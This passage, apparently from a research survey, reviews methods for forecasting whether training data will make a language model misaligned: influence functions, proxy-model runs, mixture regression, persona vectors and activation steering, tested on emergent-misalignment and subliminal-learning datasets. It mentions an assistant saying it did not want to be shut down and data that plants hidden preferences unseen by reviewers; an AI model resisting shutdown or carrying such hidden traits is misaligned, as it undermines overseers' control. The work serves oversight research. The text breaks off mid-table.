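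In practice, researchers replace H with G + λI, where G is a version of the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues and λ is a small positive constant. This guarantees an inverse, but the formula then estimates the result of starting from the finished weights and lowering the loss on z, with penalties for changing the model's outputs on the training data and for moving the weights, instead of the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues called this the proximal Bregman response function. According to Bau Lab's *Importance of training data points*, they found that influence functions match it closely and concluded that researchers should judge influence functions against it instead of against retraining.

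This only partly defends influence functions, because it explains what the numbers mean but not what training will do, which is what an approver wants to know. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the substitute target captures real training, and they expect it to miss cases in which a model reorganizes its internal workings.

The substitute may still suit a forecaster better than the original, since it starts from existing weights and estimates the effect of a little more training. But it only loosely resembles fine-tuning, because an ordinary fine-tuning run has no penalty for changing the model's answers to old data, and its many steps can move the weights far from their starting values.

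### Scoring data before the trained weights exist

Most proposed runs start from an existing model, so one option is to compute the gradients at that model's weights. If θ stands for those weights and η for the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent on example z changes the loss on a test text z′ by approximately

−η ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on z makes z′ more likely. If z′ is a sycophantic answer, a dataset whose gradients mostly align with the gradient of z′ should make the model more sycophantic, at least at first. This calculation needs no Hessian and is accurate for a small enough step, but it becomes less reliable as the weights move away from θ.

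A forecaster also has to find a suitable z′, because no misaligned model exists yet to generate one. The misaligned options in the multiple-choice tests from *Alignment Forecasting* could serve as z′.

Another option is to train a smaller proxy model on the data and compute influences there. This works only if the same examples matter to both models, and one result from Grosse and colleagues is discouraging. They looked for the pretraining text behind an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. In an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages merely shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". In a 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passages included a scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew and a story about a man close to death in the desert.

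Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, use gradients from early in fine-tuning. Their aim is to choose the fine-tuning examples that best teach a particular skill, and they run into the same circularity as a forecaster. The influence of an example depends on the weights later in the run, and those depend on which examples the developer chooses. They get around this with a short warmup:

1. Fine-tune the model for four passes over a random 5% of the data, saving a copy after each pass. To reduce computation, freeze the original weights and train only a small add-on to them.
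2. At each saved copy, compute the gradient for every candidate example and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Do the same for a few examples of the desired skill.
4. Score each candidate by how closely its gradients match those of the skill examples.

With θᵢ for the weights after pass i and ηᵢ for the average learning rate during it, the score is

Σᵢ ηᵢ cos( ∇L(z′, θᵢ), Γ(z, θᵢ) )

Γ is the step the training algorithm would take on z. It differs from the plain gradient because Adam, the usual algorithm for fine-tuning, rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. The cosine compares only the directions of the two lists. Without it, the score would heavily favor short examples because their gradients tend to be larger.

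Xia and colleagues applied this to about 270,000 examples from general instruction datasets, with three benchmarks as targets. They used nine examples to represent one benchmark, a reading test in nine languages. Training on the 5% of data with the highest scores often beat training on all of it, and scores computed with small models could also be used to choose useful data for larger models and models from other families. Skipping the warmup made the selection worse, which suggests that gradients at the starting checkpoint alone lack important information.

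A drawback of LESS for an approver is that it requires some training first. Its warmup processes as many examples as a fifth of one full pass over the data. The results also cover only choosing data to teach skills, so they don't show that the scores can predict how much a model will change or whether it will become dishonest.

### Three tests by retraining

In 2026, three teams tested influence scores on language models by changing the training data and retraining. They computed the scores from models that had already trained on the data, so these tests were easier than a real forecast. If influence scores failed here, there would be little reason to expect scores computed before the run to work.

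Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied emergent misalignment using three datasets of bad advice, on cars, careers and education, with 5,900 training examples in each. Their main model was OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. After fine-tuning, they asked each model 44 questions ten times, and a second language model graded the answers. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times for each way of choosing them, varying the starting values and the order of the data. For comparison, they also ranked the examples with WildGuard, the classifier of harmful text. These are the results for career advice:

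| Examples removed (20%) | Share of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The scores reflect real differences between examples that are all bad. One of the most influential answers advises someone returning to work after three years away to say they were undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a free beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. Answers that were more blatantly wrong and overconfident tended to have more influence, but choosing examples by those qualities changed misalignment less than choosing them by influence did.

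The test questions don't have to cover every situation in which the trait might appear. Scores based on half of the questions worked about as well as scores based on all of them, and scores based only on questions about everyday personal advice still predicted answers about safety or the model's worldview. However, all 44 questions come from the same small family of prompts.

The results are evidence against relying on proxy models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the scoring with ten other models from the Qwen and Llama families. All became misaligned, but not because of the same examples. On the car dataset, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, and on the other two datasets it was sometimes negative. Two runs of the same model with different seeds gave correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores generally changed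 misalignment less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. A model from the same family was not reliably a better guide than one from a different family.

This seems to conflict with LESS, which used small models to select good data for larger ones. The results probably differ because selection was easier in LESS. Xia and colleagues selected from a varied pool, where much of the gain may come from finding the right kind of task, and a small model could easily identify the same kind as a large one. Paulo and colleagues ranked thousands of similar pieces of bad advice. A proxy model may therefore be good enough to show which of several data sources is dangerous, but much less useful for choosing examples within that source.

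Kowal and colleagues used an easier kind of dataset. It covered four subjects (political opinions, medical advice, computer code and grade-school math), and in each, half of the examples were sound and half were flawed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on the examples, ranked them, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the models. A language model then graded how "evil" or sycophantic the models' answers were on a scale from 0 to 100.

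They also changed the output f from the probability of a particular answer to the model's activation along a persona vector, a direction in its activations that corresponds to a character trait. This is meant to stop the scores from depending on the wording of the test answer. For one answer about taking revenge, ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms and tax relief, apparently because the answer mentioned laws and privacy. The new version pointed to data about criminality and conspiracy theories.

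The new version separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions on all four subjects. Training on the 10–20% of examples with the highest influence scores could produce a more "evil" model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an "evil" score of about 1, and the model trained on the selected part scored roughly ten times higher. An average over the whole dataset can therefore hide a dangerous subset, which matters if a later stage of training uses only part of the data.

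Ranking examples is easier when the data mixes sound and flawed ones, because a good classifier can often tell them apart without gradients. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the harm classifier WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Removing data by EK-FAC score still reduced misalignment slightly more than removing it by WildGuard score, so influence scores add a little to a harm classifier on mixed data of this kind.

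Kowal and colleagues also tried a real dataset of human conversations. Training a base model on all of it raised the "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. They also used a much simpler method, which uses activations and no gradients, to select the best 5% of the data. Training on that 5% gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of only 0.8. The harm was small to begin with, so the result is weak evidence about more serious problems.

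Sindlinger and colleagues tested pretraining, where the relevant text may be a tiny part of the data. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then repeated the training without the text that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed text had evidently made the difference. They then checked whether that text appeared among the ten most influential sentences.

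The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the pattern reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself"), where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, it was at most 35%. These figures understate how useful the rankings are, because many of the other sentences were still relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" is to "The boy hurt himself". The study used one seed per model.

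The facts also show how hard it can be to predict what a model will learn. For each fact, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both of its entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often those that mentioned only one. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models probably inferred many answers from related text. A model could therefore easily learn a fact even if a search of its training data finds no statement of it.

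The studies differ on whether the Hessian is worth computing. Paulo and colleagues found that comparing gradients worked nearly as well as EK-FAC for fine-tuning, but in the pretraining study it was consistently the weakest method. If this difference holds up, it helps forecasters, because most proposals they judge will be for fine-tuning, where comparing gradients is also the method they can use before the run.

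### Forecasting the effect of a whole dataset

The objection about group effects is most serious when an approver has to judge thousands of new examples at once, as is usually the case. Adding up the examples' influences ignores interactions between them, as a linear datamodel does, and Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores cannot capture these interactions.

Scores computed at the end of training have a more basic problem. At a true minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel, so their influences add up to zero. In the example with 1, 2 and 3, the influences on the mean are −1, 0 and +1. The scores can show which examples push a trait up or down relative to the rest of the dataset, but their sum gives no information about how much of the trait the whole dataset produces. Real runs stop short of the minimum, so the influences cancel only partly, but probably enough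 to make their sum a poor forecast.

Gradients at the starting checkpoint don't cancel in this way, and their sum indicates the direction in which the dataset will first push the model. But extrapolating from them can greatly overestimate the size of the effect. In the study of bad advice, OLMo gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time before fine-tuning and about 45% afterward, and a random 5% of the data, 295 examples, was enough to reach roughly the same level. Scaling the effect of those 295 examples linearly to all 5,900 would predict a rise of about 800 percentage points. Measuring the trait on a scale without an upper limit, such as the logarithm of the odds, would make the error less extreme, but the later examples would still have much less effect than the first ones.

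Summed influence scores predict the order of groups' effects better than their size. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by influence, divided them into ten groups of 590 and trained a separate model on each group. Misalignment mostly rose with predicted influence, from about 20 points below the level for a random tenth of the examples to about 20 points above it. The summed scores therefore ranked the groups roughly correctly, even though they ignore interactions between examples.

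Kowal and colleagues also tried to deal with groups directly. They sorted examples by the concepts that a language model detects in them, then removed the most influential concepts instead of the most influential examples. This also changed the "evil" score, and it worked better with persona vectors than with ordinary influence functions. It can catch many examples that share a theme, but a concept's score is still a sum over its examples. Sindlinger and colleagues mention, but did not test, a newer method by Heo and colleagues that includes interactions in the formula.

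## Small proxy runs and what carries over to a larger model

Adding up the influences of thousands of examples ignores how they interact. A small trial run avoids this problem because the proxy model trains on all the examples together, but a larger model may respond to the same data differently. Most of the evidence comes from pretraining, where developers routinely compare datasets with small runs before paying for a full one. That evidence covers loss and scores on benchmarks (standard tests of knowledge and skill), and unwanted traits may carry over differently.

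The procedure starts with training a small model on each candidate dataset and measuring its loss or benchmark score. There are then three common ways to extrapolate:

- **Ranking.** Assume that the dataset that is best for the small model will also be best for the large one.
- **Scaling laws.** Train models of several sizes on each dataset, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the target size.
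- **Mixture regression.** If the candidates are different mixtures of the same sources, fit a regression that predicts the result from each source's share. This also gives predictions for mixtures nobody has tried.

A simple scaling law for loss is

L(C) = A / C^α + E

where C is the amount of compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, and A and α describe how the rest shrinks. Suppose we measure compute in multiples of a pilot run, and two corpora (bodies of training text) follow the made-up laws 0.6/C^0.2 + 2.6 and 0.9/C^0.2 + 2.4. In the pilot, the first corpus has the lower loss, 3.2 against 3.3. With 50 times as much compute, the second has the lower loss, 2.81 against 2.87. The curves cross at about 7.6 times the pilot's compute, so ranking the pilots picks the wrong corpus. A fitted law would pick the right one, but only if the small runs determined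 its parameters precisely enough to detect a final difference of 0.06.

### Losses at 175 and 370 times less compute

For the comparison of losses described earlier, Khaddaj and colleagues trained models of 40 million to 760 million parameters. Six of their ten datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and algorithms like DsDm had selected the other four from larger pools. They increased training tokens in proportion to model size, so compute grew roughly with the square of the parameter count. The 57-million-parameter model, 13 times smaller than the largest, therefore used 175 times less compute.

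They measured loss on two general collections of text and four benchmarks, and correlated the small models' losses with the large models' losses across the ten datasets. The correlations were generally high when the small models used 175 times less compute. With the 40-million-parameter model, which used 370 times less, they stayed high on four of the six test sets but broke down on SQuAD, which asks questions about a given passage, and TriviaQA, which asks for facts. The correlations in average loss also did not hold for some individual questions. The small and large models' losses correlated well on most questions in HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, but on a smaller share of SQuAD questions.

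These correlations come from only ten datasets, some of which differ a great deal. Developers more often compare versions of one corpus that have been filtered slightly differently, and those are probably harder to rank.

The same study tested whether small networks can supply datamodels for large ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, datamodels from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21, and those from networks 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the score fell sharply only when the networks were more than 1,000 times smaller. But even 0.21 is a low score, and it is compatible with the kind of disagreement that Paulo and colleagues found when different language models ranked the same pieces of bad advice.

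With DsDm, proxy models of at least 125 million parameters all selected pretraining data that was much better for the 760-million-parameter target model than a random sample. The advantage began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the target's compute.

### Picking the better of two corpora

A developer often needs to know only which of two datasets is better. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often results from small models correctly identify the better one. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora included well-known collections of web text and versions of them with sources removed, fewer duplicates or stricter quality filters. The researchers scored each model by its average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and used the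 mean of three complete runs at the largest size as the true result.

Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of pairs that the forecast puts in the right order:

decision accuracy = (1/|P|) Σ 1[ sign(ŷ_A − ŷ_B) = sign(y_A − y_B) ]

P is the set of all pairs of corpora, ŷ is the predicted score, y is the true score, and the term in the sum is 1 if the two signs agree and 0 if they don't. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. Here is a made-up example with four corpora:

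| Corpus | Score of the small model | Score of the large model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 46% |
| B | 30% | 48% |
| C | 28% | 42% |
| D | 26% | 41% |

The small models order every pair correctly except A and B, so the decision accuracy is five out of six, or 0.83. A developer who relied on them would choose A and lose only two percentage points. In DataDecide, the standard deviation between runs of the same 1-billion-parameter recipe was as high as two points on most benchmarks for some corpora, so a single large run might also have put A and B in the wrong order.

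Ranking the 25 corpora by the scores of their 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of pairs in the right order. About 60 of the 300 pairs were wrong, presumably mostly those with similar scores. Each small model used about 2% of the compute of a target model. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute used for the small models.

The compute needed for prediction depended heavily on the benchmark. ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, was predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target run. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, became predictable only from partly trained versions of the target models. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) reports that in small models, the ranking of two corpora reverses between a test of grammatical acceptability and a test of keeping track of a changing situation. A ranking on one test therefore can't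 be assumed to hold on another.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of scaling laws, and none gave better decisions than ranking for the same compute, even though scaling laws can predict crossings. Their standard version first predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Even when they fitted it to every model size below the target, its predictions were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, more than the difference between A and B above. An error of that size harms a ranking if it varies between corpora, but not if it is the same for all of them. One version with more parameters had an average relative error of 231%, which shows how easily a flexible curve can give wrong predictions beyond the data it was fitted to.

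### Why likelihoods predict better than accuracy

A multiple-choice score changes only when the right answer overtakes the most likely wrong one. Suppose a small model trained on corpus A gives the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong answer 50%, while one trained on corpus B gives them 20% and 50%. Both models get the question wrong, so their accuracy is the same. But the model trained on B is closer to getting it right, and if the trend continues with size, a larger model trained on B will probably be the first to do so.

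A proxy can be informative even when it scores no better than chance. On 1,000 questions with four options each, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of 1.4 points, so small differences in accuracy between two such proxies are mostly noise. Their probabilities for the right answers can still differ consistently. On HellaSwag and on COPA, a test of cause and effect, Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models that did no better than random guessing had losses that correlated highly with the large model's.

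In DataDecide, scoring the small models by the likelihood they gave the answer text, instead of by accuracy, made several benchmarks more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target's compute, roughly what one of the 10-million-parameter models used. These included two programming tests on which the small models' accuracy had been almost useless for prediction. The switch did not help on two mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy became the better predictor as the proxies approached the target's size.

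The best likelihood measures at small scale were the probability of the right answer alone and the total probability of all the options, neither of which compares the right answer with the wrong ones. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may show how much text on the subject the model was trained on. That is useful for predicting benchmark scores but a reason for caution when predicting traits, because a model trained on text that resembles a sycophantic answer may still not choose that answer.

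Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a general reason why some benchmarks predict well. For each benchmark, they measured signal, the largest difference between any two models' scores divided by the mean score, and noise, the relative standard deviation of the score over the last few saved copies of one training run. Neither alone correlated with decision accuracy, but the ratio of signal to noise did (correlation 0.79). The noise can be considerable. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the score varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 copies from a single run. Averaging the score over several copies reduces the noise and takes little extra compute.

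Low loss on ordinary text is a much weaker guide to difficult reasoning. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 existing models on six demanding tests of mathematics, science and programming. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with the models' scores. The researchers then ran each model on solutions written by stronger models and measured, for example, how often its top prediction for the next token matched the solution, giving extra weight to rare tokens. A combination of such measures reached a correlation of 0.81 on tests not used to choose it. Similar measures ranked the DataDecide corpora as accurately as direct benchmark testing did, with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

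### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

DataDecide used the same training settings for every corpus at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can favor one dataset over another, because the best settings depend on the data. They trained 125-million-parameter models on the web corpus DCLM and on a version with more of its repetition removed. The original gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one ordinary learning rate, but the version with less repetition was better on both at a slightly higher rate.

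To explain such reversals, Wang and colleagues consider a single step of training. With learning rate η, training loss ℓ and validation loss ℓ_val (the loss on separate test text), the step changes the validation loss by approximately

Δℓ_val ≈ −η ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ + (η²/2) ∇ℓᵀ H ∇ℓ

The first term is the gradient match used earlier to score examples before a run. The second term depends on the curvature H of the validation loss and measures how much of the gain from a good match is lost when the step overshoots. It grows with the square of η, so it hardly matters when η is tiny but can outweigh the first term at ordinary values.

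Suppose dataset 1 has a gradient match of 1.0 and a curvature term ∇ℓᵀH∇ℓ of 20, and dataset 2 has a gradient match of 0.8 and a curvature term of 4. At a learning rate of η = 0.01, dataset 1 lowers the validation loss by 0.0090 and dataset 2 by 0.0078. At η = 0.05, the reductions are 0.025 and 0.035, so dataset 2 is better. The ranking switches at η = 0.025, with the same data and model.

The remedy is to train the proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This leaves them poorly trained, but how they rank the datasets then depends mostly on the gradient match, which tends to rank datasets the same way in small and large models. Wang and colleagues argue that the match also reflects how similar the training data is to the test text, and that this similarity limits how low the loss can go even with the best settings. They prove a version of the ranking claim for random-feature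 models, simple networks in which only the last layer learns. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, two datasets will, with high probability, rank in the same order as they would in an infinitely wide network.

One study tested whether small models predict a large model's results better when trained at very low learning rates. It used 23 datasets and tuned the large models' settings separately for each. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between each of three kinds of small model and GPT-2 Large was below 0.75. At rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92 for all three. Choosing a shortlist with the standard proxies could raise validation loss by more than 0.25, which is large for such comparisons.

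These results are good evidence that the learning rate matters. But the remedy predicts which dataset would be best after someone tunes the settings for it, while an approver has to judge a proposed recipe that already specifies a learning rate. If that rate is poorly suited to the data, the run could differ from the prediction. Wang and colleagues also studied only training that uses each example once, while fine-tuning often repeats its data several times.

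### Forecasting mixtures

Pretraining corpora usually combine web pages, code, books and other sources, and the developer has to choose the proportions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, treat this as a regression problem, much like a datamodel whose inputs are the shares of whole sources instead of the presence of individual examples:

1. Draw many random mixtures of the sources.
2. Train a small proxy model on each and record its loss on some target text.
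3. Fit a regression that predicts the loss from the proportions.
4. Use it to score a very large number of new mixtures, and train the large model on the average of the best 100.

The team trained 512 proxies on mixtures of 17 sources, using one billion tokens for each proxy, which they describe as having one million parameters. They then compared predictions from these runs with the losses of 64 models that had one billion parameters and were each trained on 25 times as many tokens. Predictions from a regression built from decision trees had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. Linear regression reached 0.88, which suggests that interactions between sources matter. The target was the loss on web text, and predicting a range of skills is harder.

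Another approach gives the regression a particular shape. Data-mixing laws, which Jiasheng Ye and others proposed in 2024, predict the loss on a given kind of text with exponentials of the proportions, in the simplest case

L(p) = c + exp(a₁p₁ + … + a_m p_m)

where p_j is the share of source j and the other letters are constants to fit. This allows for diminishing returns. If the loss on code were 1 + exp(−2p), where p is the share of code in the data, raising p from 0% to 10% would lower the loss by 0.18, but raising it from 50% to 60% would lower it by only 0.07.

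*Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) compared such methods during the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The exponential form fitted best overall once there were about three proxy runs per source, and the decision trees needed more runs. The researchers also found from the RegMix code that its "one-million-parameter" proxies were closer to 15 million. Proxies that really had one million parameters gave a rank correlation of only 0.73 with one-billion-parameter models, compared with about 0.89 for proxies with 15 million or more.

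Chen, Murray and colleagues got a better large model when they penalized mixtures far from the data's natural proportions than when they simply chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. An optimizer tends to find mixtures whose loss the regression underestimates, so a forecast deserves less trust when someone has chosen the mixture to score well on it.

Later methods try to make the proxy runs more efficient or to include more of the training recipe. In a simulation, *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) matched RegMix's ranking with about 25% fewer runs by using statistical design to choose the trial mixtures. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (2026) describes RegMix-D, a successor to RegMix that uses changes in proxy loss during training to plan mixtures that also change during training.

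RegMix assumes that the order of mixtures is the same at every size, and this assumption has limits. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained small, medium and large models on one mixture of mathematics and factual text. Going from small to large lowered the loss on mathematics by 2.4 times as much as going from small to medium. For factual text, the ratio was 4.3. The best proportions can therefore change as models grow. Their law includes the model's size M as well as the mixture r:

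L(r, M) = C + Σᵢ Kᵢ / ( ⟨tᵢ, r⟩^αᵢ · M^βᵢ )

Each i is an underlying kind of content, such as factual recall, and ⟨tᵢ, r⟩ is its share of the mixture. Since αᵢ and βᵢ can differ between kinds of content, the best mixture can depend on M. A second formula converts losses on many test sets into benchmark scores. Li and colleagues fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, 150 million of them active for any one token. They then used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The benchmark results were up to 3% better than with earlier methods.

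### How far the tests reach

The table shows the comparisons that include a figure for agreement between small and large models. The compute ratios are estimates based on parameters multiplied by training tokens.

| Study | Parameters, proxy to target | Target compute ÷ compute of one proxy run | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnusson and colleagues | 150 million to 1 billion | about 50 | about 80% of pairs |
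| Wang and colleagues, standard learning rates | 125 million to 774 million | about 40 | rank correlation below 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues, tiny learning rates | 125 million to 774 million | about 40 | rank correlation above 0.92 |
| Chen, Murray and colleagues | 30 million to 1 billion | about 1,100 | rank correlation 0.90 |
| Liu and colleagues | "1 million" to 1 billion | 25,000 as reported, about 1,700 with 15-million-parameter proxies | rank correlation 0.97 |

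A decision accuracy of 80% corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.8 if the scores are approximately normally distributed, so DataDecide's result is closer to the others than it looks. The order of the rows also shows that the compute ratio doesn't determine how well a proxy works. The variety of the datasets, the choice of score and the training settings matter at least as much.

All of the target models in the table are small by current standards. Training the largest one in DataDecide took about 7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Liu and colleagues put the training data for Llama 3 at up to 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 405B model would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 50,000 times as many as the DataDecide model. Frontier runs in 2026 are probably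 larger.

A few tests use larger models but compare fewer datasets. Liu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, and their data mixture beat one chosen by people on most benchmarks. Training each model took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, almost 9,000 times fewer than Llama 3.1 405B took. Heineman and colleagues used models with at most 3.2 billion parameters to predict the benchmark scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, with errors of about 2–3% on several benchmarks. They did not test whether small models can rank datasets for a large one.

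A frontier developer can start from a relatively large proxy. A pilot with a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B would be within the range of proxy-to-target ratios that researchers have tested, but it would use about 50 times as much compute as DataDecide's largest model. Applying these results to such a pilot assumes that rankings are as stable between large and very large models as between small and medium ones. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, notes that RegMix's predictions aren't guaranteed to hold outside the range of models and data used to fit them. The review says the same of AutoScale, a rival method that lets the best mixture change with the amount of data.

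## Forecasts from the current model's internal activations

Some methods forecast behavior using the model that the developer is about to fine-tune, without training it or a smaller proxy. They run the fine-tuning data through the model and examine its activations, the numbers that each layer produces for every token. In Qwen2.5-14B, each layer produces 5,120 numbers per token, which we can treat as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. Some directions in this space correspond to character traits. If the data pushes the activations in the direction for sycophancy, training on it may make the model more sycophantic.

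This reasoning assumes that training on data that activates a direction moves the model in that direction, and that the direction keeps its meaning during training. The methods also require access to the model's weights, which isn't needed when a language model reads the dataset as text, as in the work of Chen and colleagues.

### Persona vectors and projection difference

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find the direction for a trait, given only the trait's name and a description. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), who reuse the method in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, give the steps:

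1. Write one set of prompts that brings out the trait and another that suppresses it.
2. Let the model answer both. A second language model grades the answers, and only coherent ones that show the intended behavior stay in.
3. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each set.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the persona vector, v.

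Researchers test whether a vector affects behavior, rather than just correlating with it, by adding the vector to the activations while the model writes. This is called steering. Adding the "evil" vector makes the model start to talk about unethical acts, and adding the sycophancy vector makes it flatter the user.

The forecast uses a quantity called the projection difference. Let a(x, y) be the average activation over the response y to prompt x. For each training prompt xᵢ, take the training response yᵢ and a response ŷᵢ that the model writes itself. Then

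ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [ a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ] · v/|v|

This is the mean projection of the training responses onto the persona vector, minus the mean projection of the model's own responses to the same prompts. Two made-up datasets show why the subtraction matters:

| Dataset | Training responses | Model's own responses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villains' dialogue for crime novels | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
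| Subtly wrong medical advice | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The crime novels activate the "evil" direction far more strongly than the medical advice does, but the model already writes villains that way when asked, so it has little to learn from them. The medical advice looks mild but differs greatly from what the model would have written.

There is also a mathematical reason for the subtraction. If the training responses were random samples from the model itself, the expected gradient would be

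Σ_y p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y p(y|x) = ∇1 = 0

When the training responses are sampled from the model itself, the first training step does not change the model on average, even if the responses sound villainous. The expected projection difference is also zero, although the raw projection could be large.

If fine-tuning taught the model to give exactly the training data's answers to the training prompts, its answers to those prompts would shift along v by ΔP, as measured in the original model. But an approver is mostly worried about other prompts, and the formula doesn't determine how far the shift will spread to them. Only experiments can show whether a large ΔP on medical questions leads to cruelty in conversations about history.

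Anthropic's researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using datasets they had built to induce evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Some of the datasets look harmless, including one of wrong answers to school math problems, but training on that one raised all three traits. Anthropic reports that the projection difference predicted well which datasets would induce which traits. Changes in a trait also correlated strongly with how far fine-tuning had moved the model's activations along the vector, but that distance can't serve as a forecast because measuring it requires the fine-tuned model.

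Datasets built to induce traits probably differ more in their effects than the ones a developer would normally choose between, which makes them easier to rank. A second test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. The researchers trained models on the samples with the highest projection difference, the samples with the lowest, and a random selection. The high-difference samples raised the trait compared with the random ones, and the low-difference samples usually lowered it. This held even after a language model removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of what remained would be hard for a reader to spot, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which promoted hallucination.

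This is good evidence that the score contains information that a reader of the data would miss. But the evidence comes from comparing extremes, so an approver can't use it to decide how large a projection difference is too large for an ordinary dataset. The approver also has to choose the traits in advance. Kowal and colleagues' method, which combines the same kind of vector with influence functions, has the same limitation.

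### Manipulating Data Features

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do without trait vectors. Their method, Manipulating Data Features (MDF), averages the model's activations at the last token of every training example:

h = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ

It then asks the untrained model a test question and adds this average to the activations at every layer while the model answers:

a′ = a + αh

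The scale factor α sets how strongly the data affects the answer. To forecast whether a dataset will create a preference for pandas, the researchers ask the altered model for its favorite animal many times and count how often it mentions pandas. For Qwen3-14B, the forecast took about 450 seconds on one chip, compared with 1,708 to 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

They tested MDF on data from subliminal learning experiments, in which a model with a preference writes text that never mentions it. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the share of answers that name the target:

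| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two forecasts are close. For Reagan, MDF predicted the right direction but only about a seventh of the rise. For New York City, it predicted a rise of 7 points, but the rate fell by 72 points. With another model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it forecast a rate of 23.2% for pandas, but the actual rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%.

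Even the Reagan forecast would have been a useful warning, since neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o, when told to look for hidden signals, found anything in these datasets. The New York result is more troubling. Fine-tuning on a control dataset with no hidden preference also lowered the rate, to 0.8%, so most of the fall seems to come from something the two datasets share. MDF missed both falls.

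The choice of α makes the hits harder to interpret. In the main text, the researchers report that they tried values from 0 to 8 and "select the best result as our prediction". If "best" means closest to the outcome, a forecaster could not make this selection without already knowing the outcome. An appendix describes a different rule, in which they raise α as far as the model stays coherent and take the strongest expression of the behavior. The reported sweeps show how much the prediction depends on α. The two instruction datasets below consist of harmless requests and answers, and the measure for them is the share of unsafe responses to attack prompts.

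| Dataset | α = −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
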